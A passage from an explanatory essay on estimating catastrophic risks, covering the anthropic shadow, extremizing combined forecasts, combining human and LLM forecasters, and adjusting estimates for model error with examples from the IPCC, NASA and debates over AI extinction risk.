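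If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the factor is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

The correction factor can never exceed 1/Q. For a disaster that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, the correction is at most 11%, but for a disaster that nobody could survive, it has no limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates of such disasters based on the historical record. They call the missing part of history the anthropic shadow.

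The problem disappears when we have evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. Astronomers can count the asteroids now near Earth and watch for exploding stars in other galaxies. The frequency of giant eruptions is harder to estimate, because most of the evidence comes from Earth and so depends on our having survived.

### Repairing the collider argument

The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders has the same problem. Even if natural collisions often destroyed planets, we would still be on one that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that avoids this problem. The other planets in the solar system haven't turned into black holes, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. We could still exist to notice if many of these planets and stars had been destroyed, so their survival is evidence of safety.

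This doesn't work for vacuum decay, a speculative disaster in which a bubble of space with different physics expands at the speed of light. We would see the bubble destroy other stars only at the moment it destroyed us. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If vacuum decay struck a typical region once every billion years, a region would have less than a 2% chance of lasting an extra four billion years, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early.

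They used estimates of when habitable planets formed to calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike less often than about once in a billion years. They then assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than a collider to cause a disaster, which puts the collider's risk below one in a trillion a year.

Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's age gives no information about disasters, such as asteroid impacts, that can only strike a planet after it has formed. If such disasters are equally common at all times, planets that formed late are as likely to last long enough for people to evolve as planets that formed early. The objection is right, and Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in a revised version of their paper that relies on the Earth's age only for vacuum decay.

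Kent also disputed the last step. Under cautious assumptions, the physicists' analysis showed only that natural collisions were ten times more dangerous than the collider, which would raise the limit on the collider's risk to one in 10 billion a year. With six billion people alive, that limit allows 0.6 expected deaths a year, before counting future generations. Tegmark and Bostrom had fixed one flaw in the safety argument, but their figure still depended on a separate argument that might be wrong.

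### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks the argument for an anthropic shadow is mistaken. He accepts that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel. If so, a long historical record is a fair guide to the rate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also accepts that observers have fewer catastrophes in their past on average, but doubts that this biases their estimates.

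Suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets and 100,000 quiet ones, and we follow them for 11 million years. Eruptions happen in half of all million-year periods on the dangerous planets and in one in eleven on the quiet ones. Each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet.

| | Dangerous planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 139 | 39,104 |
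| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Suppose we live on a planet with one past eruption. Of survivors on dangerous planets, 39% have this record, compared with 10% of survivors on quiet planets. Those percentages alone favour the dangerous rate by about four to one. But survival was 281 times as likely on a quiet planet, so together the evidence favours the quiet rate by 72 to one.

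If both kinds of planet exist, almost anyone would accept the 72 to one. The dispute is about a universe that contains only one kind, and we don't know which. In a large enough universe, some people will survive on some planet even if the dangerous rate is correct. Supporters of the shadow can then argue that we were bound to be among the survivors, so our survival tells us nothing about the rate. They must assume that we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist.

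Their opponents need to treat our survival as evidence. One way is to adopt the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) explains that this assumption, which treats us as a random choice from all *possible* observers, also cancels the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in history is evidence that humanity will probably end soon. But the assumption also has the awkward consequence of favouring any theory that fills the universe with more people, even before we make any observations.

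Thomas tries to avoid relying on it. He says we should match our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and not worry about what someone would believe if they didn't know who or where they were. He imagines a Martian whose survival doesn't depend on the Earth's volcanoes. She can learn from the Earth's long survival that deadly eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts should agree with her, since they differ only in which of the two they are.

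The Martian's inference is sound if she would have been watching the Earth whatever happened to it. In Thomas's own example of a diet study, people's survival to 100 is weak evidence about their diet if the researcher sought them out because they had already reached that age, but strong evidence if the researcher picked them when they were young and they all reached it. The Martian was supposed to settle a question close to whether we are more like the first group or the second.

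A reader in a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* raised the example of habitable planets. Most planets can't support life, yet we live on one that can, and the obvious explanation is that we couldn't have lived anywhere else. Someone who judged by the Earth alone would greatly overestimate how common such planets are. This is a good reason to be careful with Thomas's conclusion, but one case where our position misleads us doesn't show that it misleads us whenever our survival was at stake.

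The choice of assumption can greatly affect estimates of natural extinction risk. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. Thomas takes this as strong evidence that the natural risk is lower. But if a species needs nearly 200,000 years to become able to study its own past, someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would say that any species asking the question must have survived that long, whatever the risk, and would look for other evidence.

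The choice of method hardly matters for vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom's method rules out a rate higher than one disaster in 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence. Thomas counts the region's survival since the Big Bang as evidence, and the same test then gives a limit of one in about 4.5 billion years.

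## Should combined forecasts be made more extreme or more moderate?

Many estimates of catastrophe, including those from the Persuasion Tournament, combine the judgments of a group. A group's average forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's, but it also tends to be too cautious. People who combine forecasts therefore often "extremize" the average, which means pushing it further from 50% or from the base rate. This has worked well on political questions, but it could make a serious danger look negligible when the estimated chance of disaster is already small.

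### Why averages come out too moderate

Imagine a coin that may favour heads or tails by any amount, with every degree of bias equally likely. Two experts have each seen one toss, and neither knows what the other saw. An expert who saw heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and one who saw tails should put it at one third.

| What the experts saw | Average forecast | Chance of heads given both tosses |
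|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 67% | 75% |
| One of each | 50% | 50% |
| Two tails | 33% | 25% |

Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which averaging the forecasts of two perfectly calibrated experts produces a miscalibrated one. Each expert watches a different toss of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. If both see heads, each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, so their average is also two thirds. It should be higher, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Two thirds would be right if both experts had watched the same toss.

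*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is miscalibrated and too moderate.

Random errors also pull an average towards 50%, because a forecast near 0% or 100% has more room to err towards the middle. Taking the median avoids this. Yet Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, were puzzled to find that medians needed extremizing too. They attribute this to people making their forecasts more moderate because they know they are missing some of the evidence. That is sensible for each person, but the group as a whole may have most of the evidence its individual members lack.

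The usual correction turns a pooled probability p into

p^a / [p^a + (1 − p)^a],

which raises the odds to the power a. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. With a = 2 the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If a is 1, nothing changes, and if it is below 1, the forecast moves towards 50%.

If two forecasters both start at 50% and then find independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the event by 4 to 1, squaring the odds is exactly right, because independent evidence multiplies the odds, giving 16 to 1. If both had read the same report, the exponent a should be 1, which leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

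### The Good Judgment tournament

A US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Their Good Judgment Project competed against four other university groups, and its volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

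The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.5 either way. Baron and colleagues looked for the value of *a* that gave the best score on 80 of the first year's questions.

| Forecasts combined | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
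|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of self-rated experts | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Median of self-rated experts | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Mean of the others | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Median of the others | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing cut the error of the experts' mean by 21% and that of the non-experts' mean by 29%, after which the non-experts' mean had the lower error. Baron and colleagues think the experts needed a smaller correction because each already had more of the evidence. These figures slightly overstate the improvement because *a* was fitted to the same questions, but leaving out any one question made little difference to *a*.

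The correction also helped in other analyses. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, set a between 3 and 4 and found that extremizing helped more than discounting old forecasts or giving more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence and knowledge. In Turner (2014), *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, correcting each person's forecasts and then averaging the log-odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a simple average, and did better on 86% of the questions.

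The method of combining forecasts can change which group is more accurate. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared prediction markets, where people bet on events, with polls of forecasters, using more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls, but polls of teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers had given more weight to good forecasters, discounted old forecasts and recalibrated the result.

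No single value of a works everywhere. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, one large study found values from 1.16 to 3.92. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

### What the formula does to a small risk

A group that puts a catastrophe at 2% is giving odds of 1 to 49. Setting a = 2 squares the odds to 1 to 2,401, or about 0.04%, which cuts the estimate almost fifty-fold. With a = 3, well within the range that worked in the tournament, the estimate falls to about 1 in 118,000.

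One problem is that the usual formula moves every forecast away from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there is far above the usual rate, so if several forecasters have separate reasons for giving it, the combined forecast should be above 40%. The formula would lower it instead. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that we have to choose which value to move forecasts away from, as well as how far to move them.

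We extremize from a base rate by dividing the pooled odds by the base-rate odds, raising the result to the power a, and multiplying by the base-rate odds. The table shows the results for a pooled forecast of 2% with a = 2.

| Starting point | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 29% |

The last row can be correct, although it looks absurd. Suppose one plant in a thousand has a serious accident. One inspector finds corrosion at a particular plant and raises the estimate to 2%. Another, who hasn't heard about the corrosion, finds an unrelated fault in the cooling system and also says 2%. Each finding multiplies the odds by about 20. Together they multiply the odds by about 400, which makes the chance of an accident 29%.

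For human extinction, nobody knows which row to use. Two people who apply the same method to the same forecast can get answers about 700 times apart if one starts at 50% and the other at 0.1%.

*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* describes how to estimate the starting point without past data. Each forecaster also predicts the average of the others' forecasts. The method uses these predictions to estimate what the group believed before its members looked at their own evidence, then moves the combined forecast away from that initial belief. This improved calibration in experiments. It would be worth trying on forecasts of catastrophe, though nobody could check the result against outcomes.

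The lack of outcomes also makes it hard to choose a value of a. Baron and colleagues had 80 settled questions, and there are none for extinction. We can't safely borrow their value, because the Brier score is barely affected by mistakes about small probabilities. If an event has a 2% chance and extremizing lowers the forecast to 0.04%, the expected score gets worse by only 0.0008, about a fiftieth of what extremizing gained for the experts' mean. A value of a could therefore score very well over a whole tournament while making every forecast of a rare event badly wrong.

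How much more extreme to make the average forecast also depends on why people are unsure. Ungar and colleagues contrast exchange rates, where experts can't do much better than an ordinary reader of the financial press, with a rigged election in an obscure country, where a few people know the result. Pooling forecasts can bring out hidden knowledge about the election, so that average should be moved further toward 0 or 100 percent. Much of the uncertainty about extinction from AI seems to be the kind nobody can yet remove.

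### When moderation is right

Lichtendahl and colleagues work out what a decision maker should do when experts' evidence partly overlaps. In one example, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default on a loan. Before seeing any evidence, everyone considers every default rate equally likely. Each expert then sees the records of two past borrowers. One expert sees two defaults and says 75%, and the other sees one default and says 50%, so the average is 62.5%.

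If the experts looked at four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, and the right forecast is 67%, which is more extreme than the average. But if they had one borrower in common, who defaulted, they saw only three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the right forecast is 60%. The average is too high in this case because it counts the shared default twice. Lichtendahl and colleagues call making a forecast less extreme than the average anti-extremizing.

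They tested their approach on about a million American home loans and 73,000 used cars, combining the forecasts of three statistical models. Only 8.5% of the loans defaulted and 12.3% of the cars were defective, so 50% would have been a poor starting point. Their method, which accounts for the base rate, was more accurate than existing methods.

People who forecast catastrophes share a lot of evidence. They read the same few reports, and participants in the Persuasion Tournament spent months explaining their reasons to one another. After that much discussion, each person's forecast should already include most of what the others know, so making the combined forecast more extreme should improve it little.

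Agreement among forecasters can therefore be a reason to make the combined forecast more extreme or to leave it alone. Baron and colleagues point out that if everyone says 60% for different reasons, we should be much more confident than 60%. Ungar and colleagues suggest that if everyone gives the same forecast, it may be best not to change it. To choose between these, we need to know where the forecasts came from, which we can't learn from the numbers alone.

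A mathematical argument supports extremizing by default. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its assumptions, moving a certain kind of average slightly further from 50% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. But the proof doesn't cover a change as large as a fifty-fold cut. Improving the forecast more often than not is also a weak reason to extremize when the remaining cases include disasters that people stopped preparing for.

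### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can also share a mistake. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, distinguish three parts of a forecast. They explain them with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads.

Someone who knows only that a fair coin will be tossed twice should give a 25% chance of two heads. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. This variation is information, because it is correlated with the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise.

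Satopää and colleagues applied this model to the Good Judgment data and found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was partly meant to remove biases. Ordinary forecasters were biased towards expecting change, as Tetlock's experts had been, while the superforecasters' bias was close to zero.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) then applied the model to ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling noise. It treats all disagreement as error, so it loses the private knowledge that some forecasters had. Prediction markets preserve more of this knowledge and also reduce bias.

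Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 10%, but a whole field relies on a flawed model that gives 2%, averaging in more of its forecasters won't help. Extremizing from 50% would turn an estimate five times too low into one about 240 times too low. We can't detect such a bias without comparing forecasts with outcomes. A possible shared flaw is a reason to move the forecast towards the fallback, which usually means raising a very low estimate.

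### Averaging probabilities or odds

Before deciding whether to extremize, we have to choose how to average the forecasts. Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds in most cases. It was more accurate than the ordinary mean and the median in the two large comparisons he knew of. Also, if everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too, so it makes no difference whether we combine the forecasts before or after the news. The ordinary mean doesn't have this property.

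The choice matters most for small risks. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for 5.5% when we have no idea which expert to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, 5.5% is the chance of the event. Extremizing the 3.2% with a = 2 would give 0.11%, far below either expert's estimate.

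A single unusual forecaster can dominate either kind of average.

| Five forecasts | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 10%, one at 1 in a billion | 8% | 0.27% | 10% |
| Four at 0.01%, one at 50% | 10% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

In the top row, the geometric mean lets one extremely confident forecaster outweigh four worried ones. Ord and colleagues showed that an argument can rarely justify a figure like one in a billion, so the geometric mean gives the most influence to the forecast we have most reason to doubt. In the bottom row, the ordinary mean depends almost entirely on one alarmed forecaster, who may have no better grounds.

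Sevilla prefers the ordinary mean when the forecasts come from models that can't all be true. Disagreements about AI catastrophe are often of this kind. Pope and Yudkowsky, for example, disagree about how training shapes an AI's aims, not only about the evidence. The ordinary mean is therefore the better choice for deciding how seriously to take such a risk, as long as we check whether one or two forecasts account for most of that mean.

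In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla worries that anyone free to choose the extremizing factor *a* may pick a value that happens to suit past questions. But he came to tentatively recommend extremizing after finding a mathematical method for choosing the amount. One version sets *a* at about 1.73, which would still cut a 2% risk to 0.12% if we started from 50%.

### Adding AI forecasters

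Combining forecasts from AI models raises the same questions about shared evidence. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Combining several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that adding a weaker model with unrelated errors can improve a group more than adding a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the best combination of five forecasts, with five models to choose from, used two from one model and one from each of three others.

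The gains can also be close to zero. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested four models on questions that also had a market price, using a score where lower is better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market price | 0.189 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market price | 0.179 |
| Market price alone | 0.176 |

Results conflict on whether combining people with AI improves accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 did better than groups of only people or only models. But in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human with the best model gave worse forecasts than the model alone. The forecasters in that tournament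 differed greatly in skill, and a much weaker forecaster can add more error than useful information.

Agreement among AI models is a poor reason to make a combined forecast of catastrophe more extreme. The models are trained on much of the same human writing, so five models that all give 2% may rely on the same argument. In *ForecastGym*, the market price was a better guide than any of the models, but a market can't provide similar guidance on extinction because people who bet that it would happen could never collect their winnings.

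## How can a forecaster adjust an estimate for errors the model leaves out?

Averaging more forecasts doesn't remove a mistake that every forecaster shares. To allow for such a mistake, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the model, such as how similar cases turned out or how often earlier models of the same kind failed. The methods for using this evidence differ in how much of it they need, and for most catastrophes there is very little.

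### Moving an estimate towards the base rate

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a way to correct intuitive predictions. In their example, an editor expects a new book to sell 15,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, they could pick the better seller 80% of the time. The difference between being right 80% of the time and wrong 20% is 0.6, so the prediction should keep 0.6 of its distance from the average:

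corrected estimate = 4,000 + 0.6 × (15,000 − 4,000) = 10,600.

An editor whose picks are no better than chance should predict 4,000. The same formula shrinks the highest of ten hazard estimates, but here the weight comes from a judgment about the forecaster's skill.

For a rare disaster, we also have to decide what it means to discount the evidence. The inspector who found corrosion at a plant put the risk at 1% when the base rate was 1 in 100,000, so the corrosion multiplied the odds by about 1,000. Suppose we want to give it half as much weight. If we think inspectors exaggerate the strength of their evidence, we can halve the distance in log-odds between the base rate and the inspector's estimate. The corrosion then multiplies the odds by only about 32, and the risk is about 1 in 3,000. But if we think there is a 50% chance that the inspector is exactly right and a 50% chance that the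 corrosion is irrelevant, we should average the two probabilities, which gives about 1 in 200. Both methods are reasonable, but the second gives a risk more than 15 times as high.

The editor can check the 80% against past sales. Nobody has a similar record of picking which of two possible catastrophes will happen.

### Learning from similar projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed Kahneman and Tversky's idea into reference class forecasting. Planners collect similar completed projects, work out how far each went over budget, and raise their estimate by enough to have covered the overrun in a chosen share of those projects. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated these increases, known as uplifts, for Britain's Department for Transport.

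| Chance of an overrun that the funder accepts | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |

Planners of a second tram line in Edinburgh, for example, had a basic estimate of £255 million. They would have needed to budget £400 million to reduce the chance of an overrun to 20%. The city later cut back its plans and opened one line in 2014. That line cost £776 million, although the budget for a longer route had been £545 million. Uplifts correct the average error, but a particular project can still go much further over budget.

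The British Treasury has used uplifts too. Guidance that accompanied its Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending, suggested adding up to 24% to the estimated cost of an ordinary building and up to 200% for new equipment or technology. Planners could reduce the uplift by showing that they had dealt with the usual causes of overruns. That is sensible if they have, but optimistic planners may overestimate how well they have done so and reduce the uplift too much.

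NASA's overruns have been much larger. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the Space Shuttle cost 4.6 times its original estimate, and that by 2013 the expected cost of the James Webb Space Telescope had risen 3.6-fold. They also cite an analysis of 34 NASA missions that found the agency had not improved in 20 years at judging how much money to hold in reserve.

Forecasters have few known past errors to use in a reference class of safety estimates. An agency can see when it has gone over budget, but it will probably never find out if it has underestimated a 1-in-1,000 risk by a factor of five.

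### Correcting a forecaster's past errors

Recalibration uses the forecaster's own record as the reference class. If 20% of the events that someone put at 10% have happened, we read their next 10% as 20%. With enough data we can fit a curve, such as

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds,

and use it for probabilities between the ones we have checked.

The curve is much less reliable for probabilities below those in the record. Suppose that events a forecaster put at 10% happened 20% of the time, and events put at 1% happened 4% of the time. A curve through these two points raises a forecast of 0.01% thirteenfold, to 0.13%, although the record contains no forecasts that low.

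In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor show that a good record can be weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

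Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that this kind of error is undetectable is a little too strong, because we could count how many of the events that the second forecaster put at 1% happened, instead of comparing total scores. In their example the true rate would be 0.5%, and about 2,000 such events would usually be enough to notice the difference. But only one event in 100 is that unlikely, so the forecaster would have to make about 200,000 forecasts, which no person could do.

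Even a long forecasting record may not apply to a new subject. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

### Weighting several models

Forecasters who have several models can weight each by how well it has matched the past. Suppose three models put a town's chance of flooding next year at 1%, 2% and 6%, and get weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted average is 2.3%.

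A weighted average of models always lies between their lowest and highest estimates. If all three models leave out a leaking dam upstream, and so estimate the chance of a flood at less than its true 10%, no choice of weights can bring the average up to 10%. The forecaster can reserve some weight for the possibility that none of the models is sound. Reserving 20%, and assuming a 10% chance of a flood in that case, raises the estimate to 3.8%.

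Climate scientists have dozens of models, but many share equations, computer code and assumptions. The IPCC warned in its 2013 assessment that its collection of models had not been designed to cover the full range of uncertainty, so the spread of their results did not directly measure uncertainty about the real climate.

The IPCC therefore placed less confidence in the models' range than the models implied. For a scenario with moderate emissions, 90% of the models' results fell between 1.1°C and 2.6°C of warming by the end of this century, compared with 1986–2005. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* called this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. The panel chose that label because it had used several kinds of evidence to estimate how strongly the planet warms while carbon dioxide is rising, and its "likely" range for that quantity was close to the range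 covering 90% of the models.

The LSE briefing *Implications of expert assessment of climate model (in)adequacy*, whose lead author is Erica Thompson, translates the discount into a probability that the models are wrong. On this reading, warming had a 66% chance of falling inside the range, a 10% chance of falling outside it for reasons the models already included, and about a one-in-four chance of falling outside it for reasons they left out.

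That figure of one in four is approximate. "Likely" means at least 66%, and the IPCC's scale has no term between 66% and 90%, so its experts may have wanted a smaller discount. The figure also counts only failures serious enough to put the true warming outside the range. If a range from flawed models would still contain the true warming half the time by luck, the discount would imply a 60% chance that the models are flawed.

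The discount affects extreme outcomes most. The IPCC didn't specify the shape of the curve outside its range, but we can see the effect by assuming a bell curve.

| Warming in the moderate scenario | Chance if the range covers 90% | Chance if the range covers 66% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5°C | 78% | 67% |
| More than 3°C | 0.6% | 7% |

Thompson thinks the real curve may have a longer tail on the hot side. Thompson also warns that the discount applies only to average global temperature, which is relatively easy to model. Using these results to model local flooding requires a larger discount. Even for global temperature, the range leaves out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans will absorb, because modellers specified the amount of carbon dioxide in the air instead of calculating it from emissions.

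The IPCC made a much larger adjustment when it assessed how much of the warming since the mid-20th century people had caused. According to the blog RealClimate, the panel's published figures, taken at face value, implied a chance of less than 0.02% that people had caused under half of the warming. The panel allowed for a chance of up to 5% because the models' structure might be wrong. If the chance would be 50% when the calculation is flawed, an overall chance of 5% implies about a 10% chance that the calculation was flawed.

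By its 2021 assessment, the IPCC had a better method for temperature. It combined the models with observed warming and other evidence, which reduced the discount it needed to apply, and called the resulting ranges "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%.

### NASA's margin for unknown risks

An engineer usually has one detailed model of a new spacecraft and no collection of rivals to compare it with. A NASA safety handbook calls for a margin between the calculated risk and the highest risk the agency will accept, and Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large it should be. They express it as a ratio of missing risk to calculated risk:

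total risk = calculated risk × (1 + margin ratio).

| Margin ratio | Type of system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | Several rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as the priority | Delta rocket |
| About 2 | New, with moderate time pressure, and cost and schedule as important as safety | Atlas rocket |
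| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule as important as safety | Space Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | New technology and extreme time pressure, with safety a lower priority | Early Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

Suppose NASA will accept a 1-in-100 chance of losing the crew of a new vehicle that resembles the shuttle. With a margin ratio of 4, engineers have to show a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500. The margin can shrink as flights reveal faults and engineers fix them. For the rockets in the study, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights.

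Benjamin and colleagues multiply the calculated risk by a factor because they think reducing known dangers often reduces unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began photographing shuttles in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs also helped it find damage from tiny meteoroids. The researchers accept that a repair aimed at a specific fault wouldn't have this benefit.

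This assumption becomes doubtful when the calculated risk is very small. If engineers calculate that a new rocket will fail once in a million launches, a margin ratio of 4 raises that only to one in 200,000, which is still unbelievably low for a rocket. The margins also come from a handful of programmes, and they apply only to a full risk analysis, not to a rough calculation with known omissions.

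Two of the three authors later proposed starting from the record of similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, point out that the failure rate of rockets has never fallen much below 1 in 200, so it would be reasonable to doubt any figure below 1 in 500 for a new one. If T is the total chance of failure and K is the chance from known causes, then the chance of failure from unknown causes is

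U = (T − K) / (1 − K),

assuming that the two kinds of cause are independent. If the analysis finds a 10% chance of failure but experience suggests 30%, unknown causes have about a 22% chance of making the system fail. Everett and Dezfuli also revise the 30% in the light of the analysis, which requires a guess about how complete the analysis is. In their example, they assume that it has found about 30% of the total risk.

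This approach works well for rockets because engineers have decades of launches to learn from. For a technology without a history, T is a guess, so the formula only gives the difference between that guess and the calculation.

NASA has recently been reluctant to publish such numbers. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, it put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125. Before Artemis II, which was to carry astronauts around the Moon, John Honeycutt, the chair of the mission's management team, declined to give a figure. According to KRDO, he said of such estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality." Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*

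Honeycutt had good reason to be wary, because NASA had underestimated the risk of the early shuttle flights by a factor of about ten, according to Space.com's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* But NASA could have published a range. If the 1 in 125 estimate for Orion included no margin for errors the model left out, adding one to four times the estimated risk would have raised it to between about 1 in 60 and 1 in 25.

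### Reporting doubts about AI models

People who build AI forecasting models mostly adjust for missing factors by judgment, as Eli Lifland did when he moved the AI Futures Project's dates. Others build the adjustment into the model by averaging an estimate from a chain of steps like Carlsmith's with a rough estimate based on how earlier predictions of extinction or technological upheaval turned out. Users choose the weights. If the chain gives 5% and the record of past predictions suggests 1%, equal weights give 3%. This makes the adjustment visible, but choosing the weights still takes judgment.

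Readers also need to know whether a published number includes an adjustment. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) that confusion about this spoils many conversations about AI risk. Some people report the number their model implies, while others first adjust it for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't account for directly. Ngo calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

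Ngo imagines someone who gives a 90% chance of catastrophe because they see hardly any plausible way to survive. A listener assumes the 90% already allows for unknown mistakes, and objects that nobody can predict the future that well. The two then argue about whether such forecasts are possible and never get to the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky.

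He recommends describing the model instead of the world, for example "I see very few plausible ways to survive". A listener can then examine the reasons and apply their own discount. He says people who give a number should explain that it comes from their model and would change with a different allowance for unknowns. He suggests basing the allowance on the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how long its maker has studied the subject and how many of their predictions have come true.

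Ngo thinks the best format is three numbers, for true, false and unknown. Suppose a forecaster rates the claim that a catastrophe will happen as 60% true, 10% false and 30% unknown. The chance of catastrophe then lies between 60% and 90%. Applying a fallback probability of 5% to the unknown share gives 61.5%, and a fallback of 50% gives 75%. Ngo admits that people, including himself, often add the unknown share to "false", which gives 60% and assumes that a catastrophe can't happen in any way the model leaves out.

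Commenters on Ngo's post also noticed that the fallback matters. One expected many of their own ideas about AI to be wrong, and this made them more pessimistic because something they couldn't predict would be hard to control. Another replied that doubt about a model is reassuring only if you have separate reasons to expect things to go well. A third suggested listing the circumstances in which the model would fail, such as AI research needing far more computing power than expected. Such a list helps with failures people can name, but Ngo was also concerned about questions framed so badly that nobody would know what to list.

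### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think no adjustment can make estimates of extinction risk from AI credible. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to adjust an estimate is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But extinction from AI is unlike anything that has happened, and we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

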